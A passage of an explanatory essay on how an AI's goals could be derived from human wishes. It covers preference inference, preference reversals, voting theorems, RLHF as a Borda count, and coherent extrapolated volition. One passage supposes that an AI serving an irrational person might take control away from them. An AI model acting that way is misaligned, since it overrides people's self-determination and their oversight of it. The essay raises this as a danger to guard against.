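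When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Adding a couple of minus signs to a program for a sensible account of Ben turns it into a program for the opposite account, so the two are about equally simple. The account on which he has no goals is probably simpler than either. A sensible account has to describe his biases in detail, and human biases are complicated. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, and seem to influence it more for chocolate than for wine.

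Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible account is more complicated, and they support this with informal arguments. All their results about simplicity also depend on using a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible account was the shortest program, but that would build the answer into the language.

The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts learning preferences with physics, where a physicist can use either of two theories that make identical predictions. Two accounts of Ben can make identical predictions and still imply that an AI should do opposite things for him.

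To choose between these accounts, an AI needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, a belief about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, which it can't get from behaviour alone. The simplest is that people usually choose what they want. This rules out the anti-rational account, but on its own it also implies that Ben wants to scroll. To reach the weak-willed account, the AI must also assume something about how people go wrong, such as that they give too much weight to the next few minutes. If Ben deletes the app on Sunday afternoon and reinstalls it on Tuesday night, that assumption makes his choice on Sunday the better guide to what he wants.

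An AI could also assume that what Ben says sincerely and calmly is usually true. This is still an assumption, because talking is behaviour too, and an anti-rational Ben who loved the videos might say he hated them.

Looking at how a person reaches a decision could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. She has a full house, and only one unlikely hand could beat her, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that she will lose. These goals are opposites, but she is rational in both cases. Somebody who could read her reasoning could tell which goal she had, provided they knew which parts of it represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner. That is much harder to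 establish for a brain than for a program with labelled variables.

Ben's friends can find out what he wants despite the theorem, because people share many assumptions about one another. For an AI, the theorem means that someone has to choose the assumptions, and the AI may give no sign that they chose badly. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes, a method with the wrong model of how people decide still returns a well-defined reward function, which may not be the person's own. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) identifies another common assumption, that a person's way of acting stays fixed. This may not hold for Ben, who could still be finding out what late nights do to him.

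### Answers that depend on the question

All of this takes for granted that Ben has a ranking to discover. Some of the best-known experiments in psychology suggest that people partly make up their preferences when somebody asks. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets like this one:

- **Safe bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
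- **Long shot:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

On average, the safe bet pays $3.95 and the long shot $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 male students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. A student who prefers the safe bet ought to ask more for it. But 127 of them (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safe bet, was rare.

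The students reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them, so they weren't indifferent between the bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough to allow for the odds, while people choosing between two bets have no such starting point.

No money changed hands in that experiment. In a later one, 14 students played the bets for real, after the experimenter had reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. When they had chosen the safe bet, they still put a higher price on the long shot just over half the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic then ran the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where 44 people gambled with their own money. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972), they report that players chose the safer of two favourable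 bets 229 times and priced the other higher in 185 of those cases, or 81%.

Economists were sceptical. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, ran experiments designed to discredit the finding as applied to economics, but the reversals survived, according to Collins and James (2015). Cox and Grether, in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, tested the effects of incentives, feedback and repetition in markets. They still saw reversals the first time people took part in an auction, although Collins and James credit the pair with making reversals less common. Practice may help people become consistent, but they can't practise choosing humanity's long-term future.

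An AI that watched the students choose would conclude that they preferred the safe bet, and one that watched them set prices would conclude the opposite, though both would have read the data correctly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises a similar concern about people who rate AI answers, arguing that many of their judgements express no genuine preference. It suggests checking how consistent each person's attitude is. The check would have to vary the form of the question to catch reversals, because someone could choose the safe bet every time and still price it lower than the other bet every time.

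Careful thought doesn't remove the problem either. In a 1974 experiment cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people what the rational choice was in a puzzle about risk, then argued for one of the answers. Some people changed their minds. They may have seen a mistake or yielded to whichever argument they heard.

Open questions avoid some of these effects by letting people answer in their own words. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 such answers from the PRISM survey. The respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries, including census-matched samples from Britain and the United States. The survey asked them to imagine giving an AI a set of core principles and to describe in two to five sentences how it should behave. One researcher sorted the answers into categories of values, a second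 independently sorted a tenth of them, and a language model sorted them all.

Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Most asked only for facts or accuracy. Among those who said more, some wanted the AI to present all sides and let them decide, while others wanted it to follow reliable sources or expert consensus. A smaller group trusted procedures such as peer review. Some wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular or politically incorrect. These requests conflict when most experts hold one view and a vocal minority rejects it. An AI that reported the consensus would satisfy some of the people who asked for truth but seem censored to others.

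*PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up with some of the same people, also puts wishes about factual truth, lying and admitting uncertainty in separate groups, though they are easy to lump together. An AI could repeat a falsehood without lying, for example, or mislead someone with carefully selected facts.

People outside the 49% may still have valued truth. The same survey also asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how important it was for an AI to be factual and informative, and the average in Chen and colleagues' sample was 88.7. People answer an open question with what comes to mind first, and they may not mention what they take for granted. The percentages also depend on how the researchers sorted the answers. The two human coders reached an agreement score of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call moderate. They also acknowledge that the sample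 covers the Global South poorly.

They also checked 50 of the respondents' conversations with AI models. Only 12 contained factual claims, and 9 of those had at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. Two cases are weak evidence, but they show how a system trained on people's choices could learn to give them something they had asked it to avoid. The users probably hadn't noticed the errors, so their choices don't show that they valued truth any less.

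### Preferences or the reasons behind them

Preferences currently dominate the dispute over whether an AI should follow preferences or values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a substitute. They gathered the papers by following citations to four well-known works, most of them about learning from human feedback, so the sample probably leans towards preferences.

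Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences aren't basic, though they accept that modelling people as satisfying their preferences has been very successful, especially in economics. They say people construct preferences from reasons and values, and some values are hard to compare on a single scale. Ben may be unable to say how much sleep a conversation with his sister is worth, but a reward function has to include an exact answer. They think an AI assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant, negotiated by the people it affects, instead of maximising anyone's preferences.

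Edelman and colleagues object that a ranking leaves out why someone holds it. Suppose an AI knows only that Ben would rather keep the app than lose it. If his sister moves to another service, the AI has no reason to expect that he will want to follow her. It would expect this if it knew that he keeps the app because of her. Two groups that disagree about free speech can also discuss their reasons, such as truth, safety and dignity, and perhaps change their minds. If we look only at their rankings, the dispute seems like a difference in taste.

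Economists and philosophers have tried to correct for flawed preferences by counting only those a person would have with full information, or by excluding choices made under conditions such as addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that somebody still has to decide what counts as full information or addiction, and that the preferences themselves don't determine the answer. They propose "thick models of value", which would record how values fit together and distinguish them from cravings and outside pressure. They say this work is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

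Preferences have two strong advantages: we can measure them, and we can show that a claim about them is wrong. Ellis and Huang could score their AI by comparing its predictions with the choices people then made. It is much less clear what would disprove an AI's claim that human connection is what Ben truly values.

The other advantage is political, because an AI that goes by Ben's preferences can't dismiss them just because a psychologist, a company or a government thinks it knows his values better. He might simply enjoy the videos. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if an AI instead separates what a person wants from what they do, serving an irrational person as well as possible may mean taking control away from them. They add that their mathematics doesn't yet capture self-determination, so nothing in it counts against this.

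That danger is a good reason to leave the final decision with Ben, but it doesn't make preferences neutral. Somebody has to choose whether to count what he does on Sunday afternoon or at midnight, and the opposite-goals result means that observing him further can't settle the question. An AI that follows his midnight decisions has made that choice too, in a way that benefits a company selling advertisements between the videos.

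The two camps differ less in practice than in theory. An AI can use Ben's reasons to work out what to offer him and still let him decide. It might remind him what he said about his sister and suggest hiding the videos after eleven. He can refuse, and his answer tests whether the AI understood him. If he accepts, he also has to say whether the AI should let him switch the videos back on at midnight. By answering, Ben himself chooses which of his conflicting wishes to favour.

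## Combining the goals of people who disagree

A person whose wishes conflict can choose which one to favour, but nobody can make that choice for humanity. Someone has to design a rule that combines many people's wishes into one result, and two reasonable rules can produce opposite results from the same wishes.

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) separates three choices that every such rule involves: whose views count, how to measure those views, and how to combine them. Measurement alone can decide the outcome. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount the future, which found rates from minus 6%, which makes later benefits worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes them worth nothing. Much of this spread seems to come from differences in how the researchers measured discounting. A superintelligence might make sacrifices for the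 distant future or spend everything on people alive today, depending on which method its designers picked.

Designers can't leave these choices to the AI or to a vote, because a vote first needs rules about who takes part. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Baum concludes that designers who promise to follow society's values still impose some of their own, and he thinks this weakens the case for the approach. Designers do impose some of their values, but the amount matters, and someone who decides that every adult counts equally has much less control over the result than someone who writes the goal alone.

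### Who counts

MIRI would count the goals of all living humans, because people who disagree about nearly everything else could still agree on that group, much as Tallinn hoped they would converge on a trusted result. *If Anyone Builds It* doesn't defend the group as ideal. A narrower group would give the people left out a reason to resist, and a wider one would require agreement about animals, future people and machines. MIRI adds that all three would still have some influence, because living people care about them.

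That influence may be too weak. Children would probably do fairly well even without a say, since most have parents who care about them. Future generations are in a worse position because people tend to discount their interests, and Baum points out that they could vastly outnumber everyone alive today. Including them directly is hard because nobody can ask them what they want, so living people would have to speak for them. Which people will exist, and what they will want, also depends on what the AI does. If an AI had to satisfy future people, the easiest way might be to create people who are easily satisfied.

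Factory farming suggests that animals get little protection from human concern alone. Baum notes that robots already manage livestock in some places, and robots that learned their values only from people could continue the present treatment or make it worse. Researchers can watch a cow's behaviour and scan its brain, but they have to make sweeping assumptions to infer what it wants. Agreeing on limits to how an AI treats animals may be easier than giving animals a share of the vote.

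AI systems raise a further problem because their owners can copy them. If every copy counted, whoever ran the most copies could win any vote. If no copy counted, and some AIs had interests that mattered, people would be excluding a majority to stay in control, which Baum compares to apartheid. Any decision to count AIs would first need a rule about copies.

Some people want others to suffer. A few murderers among eight billion people would barely affect a total of everyone's goals, so the greater danger is a large group that wants to persecute a small one. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, observes that popularity doesn't make a discriminatory policy just. Excluding the persecutors would require someone to define who is unfit, and Baum warns that past definitions of madness have changed dramatically. A narrower remedy is to ignore the persecutors' wish to harm but still give full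 weight to their interest in food, health and freedom. Designers would still be making a moral judgement, but they would have less power to silence their opponents.

People can bias an AI that combines human values by changing who is counted. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, imagines an AI that follows the values of everyone currently alive. Anyone who wanted to change its goal would have a reason to kill the people who disagreed. Past genocides have already affected how much weight different groups' values would get, since Indigenous peoples would make up more of the population today if colonisers had killed fewer of them.

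The powerful might also not accept equal weight. A government that could build a superintelligence by itself would give up most of its influence over the future by accepting one share per citizen. Extra weight has secured agreement before, although it went to small states. The compromise of 1787 gave each American state two senators regardless of population.

However, giving powerful groups more weight so that they take part would reward power. If weight depended on the ability to build the AI, everyone would have a reason to acquire that ability before the weights were set. Unequal weights would also have no natural limit, because each country could argue for a little more. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) suggest setting the weights of different groups democratically, for instance through a deliberative council advised by experts.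 But people would then argue about who sat on the council.

Abundance may be a better way to persuade powerful people to accept equal weight for everyone's goals. If resources are as plentiful as Tallinn calculated, powerful people could accept this and still get nearly everything they want except control over others. No fair offer would satisfy a ruler who mainly wants that control.

### Majorities that go round in circles

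Suppose everyone has agreed who counts, and 100 people rank three possible futures as follows.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | A | B | C |
| 33 | B | C | A |
| 33 | C | A | B |

People prefer future A to B by 67 to 33, B to C by 67 to 33, and C to A by 66 to 34. Whichever future an AI brought about, roughly two-thirds of them would have preferred one of the others. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century that majority preferences can form a cycle like this even when each person's ranking is consistent.

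If one majority prefers future A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, voting on two futures at a time and keeping the winner doesn't help, because whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the final winner. Starting with A against B leads to C, starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with A against C leads to B.

Cycles may be unusual in practice because real opinions are far from random. They become common in large groups if every combination of rankings is equally likely, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that even small systematic departures from this assumption can make them much rarer. A rule for choosing humanity's future still has to produce an answer when a cycle occurs.

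Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. He considered rules that take each person's ranking and produce a collective one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out the conditions he wanted a rule to meet:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
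- If everyone prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- The collective order of x and y depends only on how people rank those two options against each other. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always prevail.

With three or more options, no rule meets all five.

The cycle above shows the idea behind a standard proof. Say that a group prevails on a pair of options if it gets its way even when everyone else disagrees. Everyone together always prevails, because the rule respects unanimity. Suppose the 67 people who rank B over C prevail, so the collective ranking has B above C. If it also has A above C, the 34 people who wanted that have prevailed against the other 66. If it doesn't, C is at least level with A, so B is above A, and the 33 people who wanted that have prevailed against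 the other 67. By independence, the smaller group would prevail on that pair whatever anyone thought of the third option. A separate step shows that a group that prevails on one pair prevails on all of them. So every prevailing group of two or more people contains a smaller one that also prevails, and repeating the argument leads to a single person, who is a dictator.

There are several ways around Arrow's theorem, each of which gives up one of its assumptions. Majority voting works well if people disagree along a single line. With tax rates, for example, each person has a favourite and likes other rates less the further they are from it. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with an odd number of such voters, majorities never cycle and the middle voter's favourite wins. But possible futures differ in too many ways for this to help much, since someone might care about liberty, wealth and wild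 animals at once.

Loosening the demand for a consistent ranking offers only limited help. Allan Gibbard showed that if only strict preferences have to be consistent, the other conditions lead to an oligarchy in which each member has a veto. Making everyone an oligarch would be fair, but any one person could then stop the group from ranking one future above another.

People could also grade every future from terrible to excellent instead of only ranking them. Ranking futures by their median grade satisfies versions of all Arrow's conditions, but only because this rule treats grades as having a shared meaning. If one person's "good" may be another's "excellent", Arrow's impossibility result applies again. This seriously limits the rule's use in a survey conducted in hundreds of languages.

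### Points, and the temptation to lie

The Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century, does not satisfy independence. With three options, each person gives two points to their favourite, one to the next and none to the last. Suppose 51 people rank A over C over B, and 49 rank C over B over A. C gets 51 + 98 = 149 points, A gets 102 and B gets 49. C wins, although 51 of the 100 people prefer A. If the organisers drop B, which everyone ranks below C, A wins by 51 to 49.

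One argument for C is that it is nobody's last choice, whereas 49 people put A last. The Borda count in effect uses B to gauge how strongly people prefer A or C. A's supporters still place C above B, but C's supporters place A below B, which might mean that they dislike A more than A's supporters dislike C. But ranks are poor evidence of how strongly people feel, and this comparison depends on somebody's decision to put B on the list. B could be just a clumsier version of C that C's supporters added.

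A's supporters could respond by lying. If all 51 claimed to rank C last, A would have 102 points, B 100 and C 98. C's supporters might expect this and claim to like B best, with A still last. B would then win with 149 points, although all 100 people prefer C to B.

Borda reportedly replied to such objections that he had intended his scheme for honest people. Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved in the 1970s that a better scheme wouldn't remove the problem. As the computer scientist Nisarg Shah states their theorem, a rule for choosing among three or more options can't have all of these properties:

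- It leaves nothing to chance.
- Every option can win under some combination of preferences.
- No single person always gets their favourite.
- Nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences.

With only two options, majority voting satisfies all four. When people's views fall along a single line, rules based on the middle voter give nobody a reason to lie. If the organisers drew one person at random and adopted that person's favourite, nobody would have a reason to lie either, but a cult with 1% of the population would have a 1% chance of deciding everyone's future.

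The theorem doesn't show that lying usually helps a voter. A liar needs to know roughly how others will vote, and one person among billions would almost never change the result. Organised blocs are the greater concern, because they can coordinate their lies and have more to gain.

### Adding up utilities

Rankings leave out how much people care. In 1955 John Harsanyi used choices between gambles to measure this. Suppose a person considers C for certain exactly as good as a gamble with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of B. If A has a utility of 1 for them and B has 0, then C has 0.9. Anyone whose choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions has a utility scale like this.

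Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences meet those conditions, that society's preferences meet them too, and that society goes along with any preference or indifference between gambles that everyone shares. He proved that society's utility W must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

In the example with 51 and 49 people, suppose everyone has equal weight and each person's values run from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best. A's total is 51. C's total is 49 plus 51 times the value that A's supporters place on C. So C wins unless A's supporters value it below about 0.04, almost as low as B.

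The equal weights and matching scales don't follow from the theorem. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* notes that the original version allows some people to count for more than others. Using a common scale from 0 to 1 is also a choice. It treats the gap between the best and worst options as equal for everyone, though that gap might be a matter of life and death for one person and a nicer view for another. Amartya Sen showed that measuring how strongly each person feels doesn't avoid Arrow's result unless those strengths can also be compared between people.

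Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's utilities represent choices between gambles and might not measure how well anyone's life goes. Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* by denying that there is a separate, precise quantity of well-being that the utilities could fail to measure. For an AI's goal, the more pressing issue may be equality. If a coin toss decides which of two people gets a utility of 1 and which gets 0, each person is indifferent between the toss and a certain outcome in which both get 0.5. Harsanyi's assumptions then require society to be indifferent as well, so anyone who thinks the equal outcome is better has to reject one of them.

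Tallinn's veil of ignorance wouldn't settle how to combine conflicting goals. Neuman points out that someone who maximises expected utility and has an equal chance of becoming anybody would choose what Harsanyi recommends. But Rawls thought that people behind the veil would arrange inequalities to benefit the worst off.

Harsanyi's result is also harder to apply when people disagree about the facts. Mongin and Pivato (2018) emphasise that it extends poorly to the framework economists usually prefer, in which people form their own probabilities. Suppose two men both want to fight a duel because each expects to win. They agree, but perhaps only because at least one of them is overconfident. Two governments could both prefer racing to superintelligence over stopping for the same reason, and a rule based on their shared preference would lead to a race.

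### How chatbot training combines preferences

AI developers already combine the preferences of people who disagree when they train a reward model on human comparisons, because they fit one set of scores to everybody's choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), explains which voting rule this amounts to.

Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of people who prefer answer y to answer z, and let r(y) be the score of y. The standard method, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, assumes that

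P(y ≻ z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns a gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a very large gap gives nearly 100%. When people disagree, there may be no scores that match all the observed percentages, so training looks for the closest fit. The Borda score of an answer is its average success against the alternatives:

Borda(y) = average over z of P(y ≻ z)

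Under ideal conditions, the fitted scores rank answers exactly as their Borda scores do. The conditions are that the developers know the true percentages for every pair and that each answer can have any score, independently of the others. To see why, consider the best fit. Raising or lowering r(y) slightly can't improve it, and calculus shows that this happens only when the predicted successes of y match its actual ones on average:

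Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

With the other scores held at their fitted values, the right-hand side is the same function of each answer's own score, and it always rises with that score. So one answer has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

If the 51 and 49 people were rating chatbot answers, the best-fitting scores would be about 0.71 for C, 0 for A and −0.80 for B. These scores imply that 67% of people prefer C to A, but only 49% do. Training would favour C over A, and the scores would not show that a majority preferred A.

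Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores, treating the minority's answers as noise. Halpern and colleagues explain that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat. A would win under that rule, so this apparent data cleaning can reverse the result.

### Copies, consensus and strength of feeling

Borda scores are also sensitive to near-duplicates. The table shows what happens if somebody adds a copy of one option to the earlier example of 100 people whose majority preferences form a cycle. An option earns a point each time a person prefers it to another option, and people split evenly between an option and its copy.

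| Options | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 101 | 100 | 99 | A |
| With a copy of A | 151 | 133 | 165 | C |
| With a copy of B | 168 | 150 | 132 | A |
| With a copy of C | 135 | 167 | 149 | B |

Each added copy of an option helps the option that beats it. This matters for chatbots because the answers people compare usually come from a language model, which tends to produce many versions of the same few replies. The number of versions of each reply reflects the model's tendencies as well as what people want.

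Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to an answer when there are many similar answers. Adding another paraphrase then barely changes the scores, provided people's preferences differ only slightly between similar answers. But developers have to choose how to measure similarity. If the answers describe possible futures, that choice would be partly moral, because people would disagree about which futures are similar. Some would see two futures that differ only in how farm animals live as nearly identical, while others would see them as very different.

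Real reward models have to score answers they have never seen, so they use the same parameters for all answers and can't set each score independently. As a result, their scores can fail to reflect even a unanimous preference, a failure that every standard voting rule avoids. As a crude illustration, imagine a reward model that can only give or deduct points for length. If people prefer the longer answer in most comparisons, it will reward length everywhere, including in the one case where everybody prefers the shorter answer. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that this kind of failure can occur with a broad family of training methods when scores are a weighted sum of an answer's features, and later work extends it to richer models. The theorem proves that such cases exist but doesn't establish how common they are.

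Comparisons also omit how strongly people feel. Suppose 51 people value A at 0.01 and C at zero, while 49 people value C at 1 and A at zero. Comparisons alone would show a majority for A, but C would produce 96 times as much utility on average. Researchers define a rule's *distortion* as the largest possible ratio of the best option's average utility to that of the option the rule chooses.

Human error reduces the problem, oddly enough. People who barely care choose almost at random, so the share who pick an answer carries some information about how much they care. This information fades as people become more reliable at picking what they prefer. Using β for that reliability, as in the rule for inferring Ben's wishes, and utilities between 0 and 1, the main results for large β are:

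- The distortion of standard reward learning, without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, is at least about β and at most proportional to β².
- No rule that gets one comparison from each person can guarantee a distortion below about β/2.

Asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can help show whether a population is indifferent or divided. Suppose half of all answers favour y and half favour z. Everyone might be indifferent, or there might be two equal camps with strong opposite views, and one answer per person can't distinguish these cases. If people answer the same question twice, those who are indifferent will often contradict themselves, while those with strong views rarely will. More generally, Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to work out how preferences are distributed across the population, under mild assumptions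 about their structure.

Designers could then choose goals other than the highest total utility. Suppose one answer gives everybody a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities together, favours the first because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. A developer with only one comparison per person can't tell which answer has the broader appeal. The extra information still depends on how the researchers ask, as it did in the experiments with bets.

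### Letting chance decide

A reward model has to put answers in a single order, so it has to break every cycle somewhere. A *maximal lottery* avoids this by giving each option a probability. If one option is drawn from the maximal lottery and another from any other lottery, on average at least as many people will prefer the first as the second.

For the 100 people with cyclical preferences, the lottery gives A a 34% chance, B 32% and C 34%. Each option's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. A beats B by 34 votes, B beats C by 34, and C beats A by 32. If one option beats every other by a majority, the lottery always chooses it, so in the example with 51 and 49 people it would choose A with or without B on the list. Adding an exact copy of an option doesn't change the other options' chances either, although adding a near-copy still can.

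A training method called Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. Developers train a model to produce answers that people prefer to those from versions of itself. In theory, the method has a worst-case distortion of about β/2, the lowest that any rule can guarantee with one comparison per person. But a maximal lottery can still choose something that 49% of people hate when 51% slightly prefer it.

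### From answers to futures

The theorems apply to futures as well as chatbot answers, because the mathematics doesn't depend on what the options are. Arrow had whole states of society in mind. An AI that ranked futures for humanity would have to break cycles, compare how strongly people feel and cope with people lying about their preferences, whether or not its designers had thought about voting rules. If they reused today's training methods, they would get something close to a Borda count of the futures that somebody had chosen to describe.

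Some of the remedies work much less well for humanity's long-term future than for chatbots. A chatbot answers millions of questions, so a lottery gives every large group its preferred answer some of the time. But humanity may get only one draw for its long-term future, and the losers would have to live with the result permanently. Developers can train separate reward models for groups with different views, or adapt a chatbot to each user. People could similarly have separate arrangements for the parts of the future they don't have to share, such as how they run their own households or, on Tallinn's figures, their own star systems. Separate arrangements can't settle whether anyone may build dangerous weapons or create new kinds of minds, because those decisions affect everybody.

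The incentives also differ. Someone paid to rate chatbot answers gains little by lying about which one is better. A government or religious movement that expected a single count to determine the future would have a very strong incentive to lie, and to fight over who was counted and which options were listed.

One response is to ask people for less than a ranking of futures. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) describes an approach that uses voting and discussion to agree on principles for AI, instead of continually adding up people's views. People might begin by ruling out losses that nothing could make up for. But absolute refusals can conflict. Baum imagines one person who would ban excessive pollution whatever the benefits, and another who would ban any limit on how people drive. If each wish has infinite weight, adding them gives no answer, and if the designers cap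 the weights, they misrepresent both people. The method therefore works only for refusals that nearly everyone shares, or that can all be honoured at once.

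## Estimating what people would want on reflection

A voting rule counts people's current wishes, including those based on mistakes. It would grant the wish of the two men who want a duel because each expects to win, even though at least one of them must be wrong. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal to act on what people would want on reflection, is meant to correct such mistakes before combining anyone's wishes.

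Yudkowsky explains the idea with a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's *decision* is to take box A, but his *volition* is to get box B, because he would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was, and he will wish he had when he opens A. Someone who knows where the diamond is and gives him box A does what he asked without helping him.

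This case is easy because learning about the diamond would barely change who Fred is. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks how Fred would want a superintelligence to be programmed. Fred would need years of education to answer, and different educations might turn him into quite different people. Some of his present wishes still apply. He doesn't know what a paperclip is, but he wouldn't want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips.

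### The procedure

CEV would extend this reasoning to all of humanity, roughly as follows:

1. Model each person's mind in as much detail as the prediction needs.
2. Add knowledge, such as where the diamond is.
3. Add thinking time. Somebody who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after another week.
4. Change each person's character in the ways they wish it would change. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people. Really he hates Steve, though he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. A Fred without the hatred would be horrified by the plan.
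5. Let the modelled people influence one another as they develop, since nobody grows up alone in a padded cell.
6. Act only where the results agree.

People's wishes about the process count too. If Fred wouldn't want his hatred included in the prediction, the AI should leave it out.

Before CEV, philosophers had proposed ideal observer theories, which define what is right by the judgement of someone impartial, clear-headed and fully informed. MIRI notes the resemblance to CEV in *If Anyone Builds It*, though it considers the topic premature. Unlike those theories, CEV starts from actual people, and it can serve as a goal for an AI even if the result doesn't define what is right.

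### Spread, muddle and distance

A prediction about Fred's wishes could be unreliable in several ways. Yudkowsky proposed three measures of this, which he expected to replace with something better:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. Fred might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can calculate.
- *Muddle* is how far his wishes contradict themselves. He might refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't.
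- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. At a short distance, he would agree as soon as he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need a long education, after which the answer would seem obvious. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

The original rules for agreement depend on these measures. Agreement grows as more people share a wish and hold it more strongly, and shrinks when others clearly oppose it. A strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might offset a weak, muddled wish of 60%. The AI also needs less agreement to block an outcome than to steer towards one. Suppose it is 80% sure that people's distant future selves would care enormously about cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. That is a fairly good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes they have, but a poor reason to fill everyone's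 life with cheesecake. If the AI's overall prediction of what people would want is too uncertain, it should ask its programmers or shut down safely.

The preference for blocking makes sense for narrow prohibitions, which leave people plenty of other options. Blocking a cure for a disease is less clearly cautious. Weighing strong wishes against weak ones also requires a way to compare how much different people care, and knowing more about the world wouldn't provide one.

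### A way to ask, instead of an answer

Yudkowsky demoted these rules before he had finished the paper. He realised that he had confused a description of a world he would like to live in with a procedure for asking humanity what world it wanted. The rules about agreement belonged to the description. If the starting procedure demanded compromise on everything, people would have to compromise even on whether to stop compromising, and the programmers' first attempt would be very hard to improve. He now thought that a good enough outcome might require the ability to rewrite the procedure entirely.

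CEV in this revised form is a first step, in which the AI works out what code humanity would want it to run next. That code could be a set of background rules, a legislature, a better way of extrapolating wishes or something else. If people wouldn't want a machine acting on their extrapolated wishes, the AI should replace itself with what they do want or shut down.

This is also why Yudkowsky didn't propose giving each person their own extrapolated wish. A collective procedure can decide to hand control to individuals, but individuals who already had permanent control couldn't redesign the rules between them. He also worried that a six-month-old extrapolated alone might never want to become an adult, because the expectation that babies will grow up comes from their parents.

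The revision makes the programmers' mistakes easier to correct, but it also removes protection for minorities. Yudkowsky acknowledged that if 80% of extrapolated humanity turned out to be selfish, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He refused to add a bill of rights to prevent this, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He hoped humanity would choose to add a bill of rights itself.

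### The case for leaving the goal open

A list of moral principles written in 1800 might well have permitted slavery. People today may be doing something equally bad without noticing, and Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could discover such errors instead of making them permanent. His possible examples included keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term *indirect normativity* for any approach in which designers specify how an AI should find its goal instead of specifying the goal. He pointed out that no ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. Even a designer who picked the right theory would have to work out its details. For example, a designer who programmed an AI with hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good and only pain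 is bad, would have to decide whether two identical copies of a happy brain contain twice as much pleasure as one. Bostrom concluded that people should let a superintelligence do some of this thinking, since it would probably have truer beliefs than they do on most topics.

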